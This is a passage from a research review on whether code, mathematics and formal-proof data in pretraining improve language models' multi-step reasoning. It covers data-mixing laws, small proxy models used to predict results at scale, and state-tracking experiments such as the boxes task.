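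The average mathematics score rose by 17.56%, again in relative terms. MATH rose by 23.17% and OlympiadBench by 47.78%, while GSM8K fell by 6.29%. Zhao and colleagues think that formal structure hinders a model on easy problems, which it can solve directly in ordinary language. Programming scores fell by only about 1%.

Their own statistics leave room for other explanations.

| Property | Original mathematics | Selected texts | Ratio |
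|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 531 | 2,821 | 5.3 |
| Derivation steps per text | 3.37 | 4.41 | 1.3 |
| Density of symbols | 0.0363 | 0.0518 | 1.4 |
| Indentation ratio | 0.0006 | 0.5446 | about 900 |

The selected texts have slightly more derivation steps but are more than five times as long, so they contain about a quarter as many steps for a given length. Because the amount of mathematics stayed fixed, the replacement probably reduced the total number of counted steps the model saw. The count is rough because the paper does not define a step precisely, but seeing more reasoning steps is not the obvious reason for the gain.

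Length could be the reason, since a long solution gives a model practice in using results from much earlier in the text. Layout could also be a reason. The paper's example scaffold solves a divisibility problem under numbered headings with indented lines, and a model that learns this format may answer hard questions more fully. The selection may also have favoured particular sources, because the mathematics corpus includes synthetic texts that Zhao and colleagues generated, which may be tidier than web pages.

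Separating these possibilities would require training on the same texts with the indentation removed, and on equally long mathematics texts that the classifier rejected. Zhao and colleagues ran neither test, and they did not vary how much of the mathematics they replaced. Their result is good evidence that the choice of mathematics texts matters within a fixed budget, but weaker evidence about which property of those texts matters.

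### Changes in expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model gives researchers a simple view of its internal organisation, because they can record which experts the router selects. Zhao and colleagues did this while their models wrote answers to mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. To compare two models, they treated the experts' shares of the work as probability distributions P and Q and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

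JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), with M = ½(P + Q)

It is zero if both models use their experts in the same proportions and grows as the proportions diverge.

Removing code greatly changed which experts handled programming questions, and removing mathematics did the same for mathematics questions. Removing code also changed some of the routing on mathematics questions, which fits the idea that the two kinds of data interact. Removing the scaffolds had smaller effects, spread over many experts. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that scaffolds improve reasoning without disrupting how the model divides work among its experts.

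The analysis lacks the baseline needed to support that reading. Routers learn during training how to assign work to experts, so two runs on identical data might also divide it differently, and without a repeat run it is hard to tell which differences are large. The models also generated their own answers, and a model that never saw bare programs writes different code, which is part of why its router will choose different experts. Most importantly, how often a router picks an expert does not show what the expert computes or how many dependent steps the network carries out.

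### What counted as code, and what it replaced

Earlier studies that found a benefit from code defined code more broadly and compared it with weaker alternatives. Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup as code, Petty and colleagues left comments in their programs, and both compared code with ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues compared bare programs with a blend that included more mathematics and more explained code. The results are compatible, because code can be better training for reasoning than average web prose and still be worse than that blend.

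Zhao and colleagues go further and suggest that mixed code and language produced much of the earlier benefit. In a plain-language summary for the conference, they advise developers to design training data around the reasoning patterns it contains instead of broad labels such as "code" or "math". But their experiments removed programs, mathematics and scaffolds, and never removed mixed code and language. Removing explained code while keeping the bare programs would directly test their suggestion.

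An older experiment helps show whether code hurts mathematical performance only by displacing mathematical data. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining a general model with 1.3 billion parameters in several ways. Every version trained on mathematics received 150 billion tokens of it. Some also trained on 400 billion tokens of code or general text, either before the mathematics or mixed in with it. The table gives accuracy in percent. BBH is a set of 23 difficult tasks, most of which need several steps of reasoning.

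| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K using Python | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics only | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 32.5 |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 32.7 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 35.3 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 35.6 |

Training on code and then mathematics gave the best results without tools, beating general text followed by mathematics by 2.8 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. These differences are small and come from single runs, but the comparison is fair because both models trained on the same number of tokens in the same order.

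Mixing code with mathematics instead lowered scores by 2.9 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH, compared with training on mathematics alone. Code displacing mathematics cannot explain this, because both models saw the same amount of mathematics. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model of this size lacks the capacity to absorb both at once. The order of training may also matter, since a model that ends on pure mathematics is tested right after training on it. The programming scores provide evidence of such an effect. The code-first model solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, before its mathematics training and 12.2% afterwards, about the same as the model that started on general text. It kept its small advantage in mathematics but lost most of its advantage in programming.

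On BBH, both models trained with code beat both models trained without it by about 3 points, which is some evidence against the view that code helps only with programming. The gain also depends less on mixing than the mathematics scores do, since the mixed model did best on BBH. Shao and colleagues do not say how much explanation their code data contained, so the gain may not come from bare programs.

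### Damaging code on purpose

Another way to find which property of code helps is to disrupt one property at a time. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, with 3,331 fine-tuning runs on models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models were already pretrained, most of them presumably on plenty of code, so the results show what a model gains from brief additional training on code, not what it learns from code in the first place.

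The code dataset consisted of 120,000 answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave to programming tasks in ten languages. The comparison dataset had 120,000 examples of instructions and answers in natural language. Each model was tested in four versions: one without fine-tuning and three fine-tuned on code, natural language or an even mixture of the two. A version trained on code, either alone or in the mixture, scored best on 64% of natural-language tasks and 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks. Chance would give about 50%, since two of the four versions included code, so the advantage on natural-language tasks is modest.

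Waheed and colleagues then altered the code answers in thirteen ways. Some changes affected meaning but left the layout alone:

- replacing the names of variables and functions with labels such as var_1
- replacing keywords such as "if" with nonsense or with foreign words
- removing the comments, improving them, shuffling them, or rewriting them to mislead

Waheed and colleagues changed the structure of programs by deleting all the spaces and line breaks, or by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the code as pseudocode, as a text flowchart, in an invented programming language, or as a numbered list of steps in plain English.

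Nearly every change lowered performance, but structural changes lowered it more on average, especially in mathematics and programming. The effects of individual changes varied widely. Pseudocode and flowcharts use far fewer tokens than real code, but often did as well or better on tasks other than writing code. Numbered steps in plain English generally did worst. Models trained on code with nonsense keywords or misleading comments often performed about as well as models trained on the original code.

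The exact syntax of programming languages probably doesn't matter much for reasoning, at least in fine-tuning. A flowchart shows a procedure's branches and loops without any executable code. Plain-English steps can describe the same procedure, but the reader has to work out from the wording which steps belong inside a loop.

The finding fits Zhao and colleagues' emphasis on visible structure but is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on explanation. If the English around a program were the main source of the benefit, deleting or scrambling the comments should have done more harm, and a full explanation in prose should have done less harm. The conflict may arise partly because the English steps are instructions for writing a given program, whereas a good question-and-answer page also explains why a method works and how someone found a mistake. No experiment has yet compared these two kinds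 of text directly.

The choice of programming language had small effects. Training on Python often gave the best results on natural-language tasks, while Java and Rust tended to do well on mathematics. Waheed and colleagues suggest this is because Python reads more like English, while Java and Rust spell out more detail, such as the type of every variable.

### Tracing a calculation back to documents

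Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked in the opposite direction. They started from a model's answer and estimated which pretraining documents had made it more likely. The obvious method would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare, which is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the outcome from the finished model instead. For a document x,

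influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer, and L(x, θ) is the prediction loss on the document. The gradient ∇L shows how training on the document changes the weights, ∇f shows which changes would make the answer more likely, and the matrix H corrects for how sharply the overall training loss rises with each change. A positive score means giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

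Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations.

For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. Many of these documents stated the method as a formula or a short program. For the larger model, such a document ranked in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures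 from their training data instead of looking up stored results.

Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents about ten times as often as expected from their share of the training data. Other code sources appeared about twice as often as expected. StackExchange pages are typical of what Zhao and colleagues class as mixed code and language, so the comparison seems to favour explained code over bare programs.

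But both kinds of source were over-represented to a similar degree among the documents that made correct reasoning less likely. So the result shows that explained code has unusually strong effects on these calculations, but not whether it helps on balance. The 5 million documents are also a small sample of the training data, at 2.5 billion tokens, and the estimate covers the feed-forward parts of the network but not attention. The calculations are too short to show where long chains of reasoning come from.

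*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies the same technique to fine-tuning and reports that mathematics examples contribute to code reasoning, with harder problems contributing more. The most useful combination was hard mathematics with easy programming tasks.

### What kind of mathematics helps

Mathematics data varies in usefulness as much as code does. Shao and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model for 150 billion tokens on each of several mathematics collections. The model reached 23.8% on GSM8K and 13.6% on MATH when trained on mathematical web pages they had selected. It stayed at about 3% on both when trained on research papers from the preprint server arXiv, no better than with no mathematics training. A 7-billion-parameter code model scored lower on both tests after training on 40 billion tokens of papers.

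This is surprising if exposure to rigorous argument helps, since mathematics papers are full of proofs. But papers often skip steps that their readers can fill in, and school problems need those steps. Repetition may also have contributed, because the smaller model made more than five passes over one 28-billion-token collection of papers. Shao and colleagues caution that papers might still help when combined with other data or in larger models.

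How developers extract text from web pages also matters. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) found in *Nemotron-CC-Math* that standard tools often drop equations or flatten the indentation of code. They collected the addresses of pages in existing mathematics datasets, extracted the text again with the layout intact, and had a language model clean it up. They then continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model for 300 billion tokens, 30% of them from the mathematics dataset being tested. The model scored 44.2% on MATH with their dataset, 9.6 points more than with the older FineMath collection. The lead was only 0.6 points on GSM8K, but 14.3 points on a test of Python programming.

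Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues credit the programming gain to code snippets, which appear in about 4% of the documents. A "mathematics" dataset can thus also contain explained code, and a "code" dataset can contain English. Many of the pages also appear in earlier datasets, so better preservation of equations and layout is a plausible cause of the gain on MATH. However, the cleaning also corrected errors, and the datasets differ in size and selection, which could also have contributed.

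*MathCoder2* (2024) describes a corpus that pairs mathematical text with matching programs written by a language model. Models trained on the programs as well as the text gained more from later fine-tuning on problems that require both written reasoning and running code. This supports pairing explanations with programs, but mainly for tasks in which the model can use a program.

A model can become very good at written mathematics without a large share of code in its pretraining data. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 237 billion tokens centred on mathematics. The data was 46% questions and answers, 19% synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and dialogues, and 35% filtered web pages, with no separate category for code. After post-training, the model scored 94.01% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult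 contest for school students.

The case shows that long written reasoning in mathematics does not require dedicated code data, but not that mathematics data alone is sufficient. Post-training began with millions of worked solutions, and before post-training the model scored only 3.33% on the same examination when it answered without an explicit thinking phase. Learning from mathematics also did not make the model a good general reasoner, since Prignano and colleagues report that it may misread requests outside mathematics or turn them into mathematical problems that nobody asked about.

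### Formal proofs

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean or Coq, so a computer can check each step. If models learn to reason from text in which every step is explicit and depends on earlier ones, formal proofs should be close to ideal training data. However, no published experiment appears to have tested this by pretraining matching models with and without formal proofs and comparing their ordinary reasoning.

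The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *From Informal to Formal*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) built about 14,000 training examples from proofs and specifications in five formal languages. They fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two general instruction datasets, UltraChat and Tulu 3, each with and without the formal examples.

| Test | UltraChat | UltraChat and formal | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 and formal |
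|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17.5 | 16.2 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | 61.3 | 62.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| BBH | 62.6 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 63.2 |
| HumanEval | 19.5 | 31.7 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 36.4 | 35.2 | 48.8 | 49.4 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that formal data may improve mathematics, reasoning and coding. The table gives little support for the claim about reasoning. On MATH, GSM8K and BBH, three of the six scores rose and three fell, none by more than about 2 points. With UltraChat, the average over all five tests rose by 2 points, but the whole gain came from HumanEval, and the average of the other four fell by half a point.

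Even a clear gain would have been hard to attribute to proofs. About 81% of the training segments were in Coq and 9% in Lean. The rest included annotated C programs and Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, so some of the data was close to ordinary code. In most examples, the model also had to write a fragment of a proof from a detailed description, which requires translation more than finding the next step. To test the underlying idea, researchers could train matching models on the same theorems in different forms, one on complete formal proofs, one on worked solutions in prose and one on programs of similar length. They could then measure how many dependent steps each model can manage on problems outside mathematics.

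## Whether small experiments predict the effect at larger scale

Most of the mixture experiments described so far, including those of Aryabumi and colleagues, used models with a few billion parameters at most. A developer choosing the share of code for a much larger model cannot afford to train that model on every candidate mixture, and so trains small proxy models instead. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the open Olmo 3 models. The developer trains a "swarm" of proxies on different mixtures, fits a function that predicts performance from the mixture, and uses it to find the mixture with the best predicted performance. This works only if large models respond to changes in data much as small ones do.

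### A formula from shares to loss

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed the function that Chen and colleagues later adapted. If the training data comes from M domains, such as code, books and web text, the loss on domain i is

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the prediction loss on held-out text from domain i, and rⱼ is the share of domain j in the training mixture. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ scales the rest. tᵢⱼ describes how training on domain j affects prediction of domain i, and a negative value means it helps. These constants all apply to a single model size and amount of training.

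Because the shares always add up to 1, adding the same number to every tᵢⱼ multiplies the exponential by a constant, which a smaller kᵢ cancels. Only the differences between the t values matter, so the law describes the effect of replacing one type of data with another, not of adding more data.

Ye and colleagues first tested the idea on models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, trained on mixtures of web text and GitHub code that were 25% to 75% code. They then added books, fitted the law to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error was 0.037 on code and 0.008 on web text. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.876 and 0.105. In a larger test with five broad kinds of text, most had little effect on each other. Code and mathematics, grouped as symbolic data, conflicted with prose, which agrees with the declines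 on language tasks in earlier experiments.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer trains three small models on code and web text and measures these losses. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.268 | 2.765 | 2.016 |
| 50% | 1.035 | 2.872 | 1.954 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 3.048 | 1.999 |

The loss on code falls by 0.233 over the first step and by 0.085 over the second, a little over a third as much. An exponential curve has this property of shrinking by a constant factor over equal steps. If r is the share of code, the curves that fit the table are

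loss on code = 0.9 + exp(−4r)
loss on web text = 2.6 + 0.1 exp(2r)

The developer can now predict the losses for a mixture that nobody has trained on. The unweighted average of the losses is lowest where exp(6r) = 20, which gives r = 0.50. With the same models and fit, but with web text weighted nine times as heavily as code, the condition becomes exp(6r) = 20/9, and the best share drops to 13%.

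### Extrapolating to a larger model

Earlier work had found that the ranking of data mixtures changes with model size and training length, so Ye and colleagues did not assume that the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. For each of 20 mixtures, they trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. They extrapolated the losses to longer training, then to a larger model, and fitted the mixing law to the results. A model of 1 billion parameters trained on the resulting mixture needed 73% of the training steps to match one trained on the default mixture.

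RegMix is a simpler method that does rely on stable rankings. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 models of only 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, with random mixtures of 17 domains. They then fitted a regression:

y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ω₁₇x₁₇

The x values are the domain shares, y is the loss on web text, and each ω estimates how much that loss changes with one domain's share. A second version replaced the weighted sum with a set of decision trees, which can represent interactions between domains. Predictions take almost no computing time, so the study could score a huge number of candidate mixtures. It averaged the 100 best-scoring mixtures and trained the large model on the result.

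The rankings were checked against 64 models of 1 billion parameters trained on other mixtures. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders was 0.97 when the trees made the predictions and 0.88 when the weighted sum did, where 1 means an identical order. The 512 small runs used, in total, about 2% as much compute as one of the larger runs.

That result concerns loss on web text. The paper's benchmarks include no mathematics or programming, and the chosen mixture averaged 47.3 on them, against 46.8 for a model trained on web text alone. This kind of search favours code only as far as code helps a model predict web pages. If code improved multi-step reasoning without lowering that loss, RegMix would not detect the improvement.

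### Whether rankings survive a change of scale

In later tests, the reliability of small proxy models depended on how developers trained and scored them. Chen and colleagues compared proxies with models of 1 billion parameters trained on the same mixtures. Proxies of 1 million parameters, the size RegMix uses, had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with the larger models, while those with 15 million or more exceeded 0.89. Part of the disagreement may come from the score, which averaged 52 tasks, including mathematics and programming. Their main test varied topics within web text, so it does not directly measure how well proxies rank mixtures with different shares of code.

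The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can matter as much as size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 data recipes and tuned the larger models' settings separately for each recipe, as developers do in practice. With ordinary learning rates, the small proxy models' rankings of the recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with the larger models' rankings. With much smaller learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. In one case, slightly increasing the proxy's learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset. An experiment that uses identical settings for every recipe may therefore partly measure which recipe suits those settings. The larger models in this study had at most 1 billion parameters.

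It is also unclear whether the best mixture itself changes with scale. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, compared two answers. Their additive law is

L = E + 1/(Σᵢ Cᵢ hᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where hᵢ is the share of domain i, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants to fit. The term for the mixture contains neither N nor D, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In their joint law, A and B depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change as models grow.

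The additive and joint laws were both fitted to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then used to predict losses at 3 and 7 billion. The additive law had an average error of 1.2% on GitHub code and 4.5% on Wikipedia, compared with 2.5% and 2.1% for the joint law. These are good predictions of loss, but they do not settle whether the best share of code changes with scale. The test used four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and only one at 7 billion, which is too few to check a ranking at that size.

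Other work suggests that the best mixture changes with scale. *InfoLaw* (2026) fits a law to a fixed pool of 500 billion tokens. The law predicts that small models do best with more high-quality data, and that larger models and longer training do best with more diverse data. These mixtures differ in data quality rather than in the amount of code, but a limited supply of good programs might have a similar effect.

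*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes that domains share some basic skills but also compete for a model's limited capacity. If competition causes much of the harm that code does to language tasks, that harm should shrink in larger models. The benefit of code could also shrink, if larger models learn the shared skills from prose anyway.

*Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025) found that the most efficient ratio of training tokens to parameters is much higher for code than for natural language. A short proxy run may therefore capture less of what a model can eventually learn from code than of what it can learn from prose. A second 2025 paper with the same main title notes that the earlier analysis covered only one programming language. Both papers study how well models learn code itself, so they do not estimate how much code helps with other reasoning.

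### What nine mixtures can show

*The Magic Correlations*, by Fan and colleagues, is one of the few studies that varied the share of code at two model sizes. It used nine mixtures at each size, combining three shares of code, from 25% to 45%, with three sources of web text.

The opposite trends for physical and social common sense come from correlations across these nine mixtures. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation between code share and accuracy was −0.77 on PIQA, a test about handling everyday objects. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a scene, it was −0.94 according to the text and −0.80 according to a figure caption. The correlation was positive on three other tests, at 0.51 for questions about social situations, 0.35 for yes-or-no questions and 0.24 for general common sense. Fan and colleagues suggest that code lacks descriptions of the physical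 world but may help with abstract logic.

With nine independent points, a correlation must be above about 0.67 or below about −0.67 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Only the negative results pass. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be strongly positive or slightly negative. The evidence that these mixtures hurt physical common sense is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they helped social reasoning.

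The evidence that the effect changes with model size is weaker still. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.12 in the model with 240 million parameters and −0.68 in the larger one. If these correlations came from independent samples of nine, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The study also covers 20 benchmarks at two sizes, which gives 40 correlations, and about two of them would pass a 5% test even if code had no effect.

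A larger reversal involved the web text. Replacing a lightly filtered collection with one filtered for educational content raised accuracy on tests of inference between sentences by 5.0 points in the small model but lowered it by 4.4 points in the large one. On science questions, the same change raised accuracy at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points. However, the two sets of mixtures also drew their code from different collections, and Fan and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the result does not show that the filter caused the reversal. It is still a good reason to test a data choice at more than one model size.

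The study also tested only three proportions of code, too few to locate an optimum, especially since none was below 25%. Its benchmarks include no mathematics or programming, so it provides little evidence about long chains of reasoning at any model size.

### Why lower loss need not mean better reasoning

Even a perfect prediction of loss would not show how well a model reasons over several steps, because loss is an average over all tokens and few tokens depend on such reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and that a new mixture raises the model's probability for the correct result from 1% to 50%. The loss on those tokens falls by 3.9, but the average falls by only 0.0039, which is half the typical error of Ye and colleagues' law on web text. The error of the fit could therefore hide a huge improvement in calculation, while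 slightly better prediction of common phrases or file headers could lower the average by more.

The choice of loss mattered in Shukor and colleagues' experiments. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture predicted to minimise average loss over the training domains, and another on the mixture predicted to minimise loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset of instructions and answers. The first model had the lower average loss on the training domains, but it scored 32% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while the second scored 37%. On most of the other benchmarks, the two models' scores differed by a point or less.

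Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring ability by scoring the probability that a model gives to correct answers, which for mathematics and programming are solutions written by people. This is a sensible measure for small models, which rarely solve hard problems themselves. But the model predicts each part of the solution given all the earlier parts. If the third line of a proof needs a result from the second, the human author has supplied it. The score therefore measures how well the model predicts single steps, not whether it can complete a long chain of reasoning from its own intermediate results. It does not measure unwritten reasoning either, since the intermediate results are in the text.

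Some abilities are also hard to predict from small models, no matter how researchers score them. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 training corpora at 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Results from small models predicted the best corpus for some knowledge tests with little compute, but the best corpus for other tasks, such as questions about social situations, was hard to predict at every size.

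### From a few billion parameters to the frontier

The direct tests used models far smaller than the largest ones. The biggest models in RegMix, in the work of Shukor and colleagues, and in the experiments on brief warm-ups with formal data had 7 billion parameters. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) tested its mixtures on models with up to 55 billion parameters, but only 1.2 billion of them were active for each token. Shukor and colleagues also trained their largest language models on only 150 billion tokens, 1% of what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. An effect of code at this scale might fade as a model trains on more data of every kind, or grow once the model is capable enough to use what it has learned.

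Wang and colleagues write that data teams at frontier companies routinely use small proxy models, and they cite Llama 3 as a case where such experiments guided data decisions. Large companies have also published some research on data mixtures, including *The Magic Correlations*, written mostly by researchers at Google, and a paper by Shukor and co-authors, most of them at Apple. But both papers describe research models, and neither compares frontier-sized models that differ only in their share of code. Reflection has disclosed more about a production model, Beam, but it chose Beam's data mixture mainly by prediction loss. The large share of code is therefore evidence that code helped lower the loss efficiently, not that it improved multi-step reasoning.

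## Tracking changing states, and why program text may teach it

The most specific proposal about how code improves a model's reasoning is that it teaches state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of things that change, such as the values of variables or the locations of objects in a story. Planning depends on this ability because choosing an action requires working out what it would change.

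### Boxes and variables

A common test is the boxes task, which Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes a series of changes. The model has to state what each box contains at the end. The table shows a smaller version with three boxes and three operations, beside the same information in simplified code.

| Text | Program | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
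|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 0 contains the key, Box 1 the map, Box 2 the cup and the coin. | box0 = {key}; box1 = {map}; box2 = {cup, coin} | key | map | cup, coin |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | box1 = box1 + {watch} | key | map, watch | cup, coin |
| Remove the cup from Box 2. | box2 = box2 − {cup} | key | map, watch | coin |
| Move the key from Box 0 to Box 1. | box0 = box0 − {key}; box1 = box1 + {key} | nothing | map, watch, key | coin |

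Neither the text nor the program lists the final contents of Box 1. But if the program ends with a test that box1 holds three items, a model has to track box1 to predict the 3. Predicting prose probably requires such tracking less often, because a story can go on for pages without depending on the exact contents of a cupboard. Kim and Schuster suggested that code therefore gives a stronger training signal than prose. This helps with reasoning in general only if the network also applies what it learned from programs to prose.

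Both parts of this hypothesis are open to doubt. Source files consist mostly of instructions and seldom show the resulting values. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), which describes a large collection of synthetic code data, points out that a line such as x = foo(y) teaches a model syntax but not which values x can take. *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) reports that models trained on text and code track variables much better when the prompt presents a prose problem as code, whereas a model that used the same mechanism for code and prose should do equally well on both. The conversion may help partly by making the logic of the problem explicit.

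### Models with and without extra code

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, made the first systematic test of whether training on code improves entity tracking. They compared open models with versions trained further on code: Llama 2 with Code Llama, DeepSeek with DeepSeek-Coder, and Gemma with CodeGemma. Each problem had one to twelve operations, and the prompt included two worked examples.

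A model can get an untouched box right by copying the opening description, so Kim and colleagues reported accuracy by the number of operations that affected each box. The original Llama 7B was correct for 97.9% of untouched boxes and 4.3% of boxes affected by at least one operation. They also used a strong random baseline, which guesses up to three objects from those the text mentions together with the box, a set that always includes the true contents.

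Extra training on code clearly improved accuracy on changed boxes for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and for DeepSeek at 7 billion. It did little for Gemma or the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With or without it, that Llama 2 did not beat the random baseline on changed boxes, and Gemma did not beat it on boxes with more than two changes. DeepSeek may have gained more than the Llama of the same size because it was trained on more code, with 2 trillion extra tokens for DeepSeek-Coder and 500 billion for Code Llama. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with instruction tuning, answered correctly for 64.9% of changed boxes.

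Mathematics had a much weaker effect. Llemma, a version of Code Llama with further training on mathematics, scored 47.86% on changed boxes at 34 billion parameters, against 45.46% for Code Llama. A Mistral model fine-tuned on solutions to mathematics problems mostly did worse than the original. But that dataset was 1.5 gigabytes, far smaller than Code Llama's code data, and Llemma started from a model already trained on the extra code, which may have left less room for improvement. These results are therefore weak evidence of what an equal amount of mathematics would do on its own.

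The evidence for code also lacks a control, because no model was trained on an equal amount of extra prose instead of the code. Kim and colleagues list several possible confounds and call for controlled training experiments. Llama 2 had already been trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text seem unlikely to have produced the whole gain, but nobody has tested this.

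The boxes task also resembles a program, so code may have helped with the format. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) instead used short stories in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places, and asked where one object ended up. Human readers, who had 40 seconds for each story, chose the right place 79.3% of the time. Models from the open Pythia family reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters, and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 89.6%.

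Models therefore do not need heavy training on code to track objects in simple stories. But the test was easier than the boxes task, because a model only had to give the correct place a higher probability than an incorrect one. Pythia's training corpus also includes some code from GitHub, so the result does not show that models learn to track objects without any code.

### Combining changes in parallel

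Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models to follow sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They found that models can learn a method that needs far fewer layers than updating the state after every change. In a transformer's hidden states, updating one change at a time would take at least a hundred layers for a hundred changes.

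The method combines the changes before applying them. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the instructions are to swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two again, and swap the first and last. The first two swaps turn ABC into BCA, so together they move the first object to the end. The remaining two swaps together move the last object to the front, and a model can work this out without knowing what order the earlier swaps produced. Combining the two effects returns the objects to ABC.

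In an idealised network, each round combines blocks twice as long as those in the round before:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) ∘ h(t, l − 1)

Here h(t, l) is the combined effect stored at position t after round l, and ∘ means applying the earlier block and then the later one. Each position covers two changes after one round, four after two rounds, and 128 after seven, so seven rounds are enough for a hundred changes.

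Li and colleagues found evidence for this by probing and patching hidden states. The share of final orders that a probe could read from the hidden states grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as the doubling predicts. In the patching experiments, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original hidden states at a single layer for the opening stretch of the text. The length of the stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Some models used a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, and these tended to do worse on long sequences.

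With both methods, accuracy was nearly perfect on sequences up to about the training length, then fell steeply on longer ones. Each doubling of the length requires another round. Seven rounds are enough for the 100 changes used in training, so a model presumably doesn't learn to perform an eighth.

Earlier training influenced which method a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the plain version, while randomly initialized ones usually learned the odd-or-even variant. This supports the idea that training data can shape hidden computation, which also motivates brief warm-ups on stack sequences. But Li and colleagues did not compare code with prose, and they leave open whether models use either method on situations described in ordinary language.

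### What models do with the boxes

Some kinds of change are harder to track than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels, using variable assignments as examples:

- a variable gets a value once and keeps it (let x = 4)
- a later line replaces the value (x = 4, then x = 2)
- the new value depends on the old one (x = x + 5)
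- the new value comes from another variable (x = y), which includes swaps

If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every problem of the last kind at unlimited length. In the paper's tests, Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell as sequences grew and was close to zero on the hardest problems.

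By this standard, the boxes task is easier than it looks. Every operation names the object it affects, so an object's place depends only on the last operation that mentions it. In the example above, the final line alone shows that the key is in Box 1. A problem with twelve operations therefore does not require twelve dependent steps.

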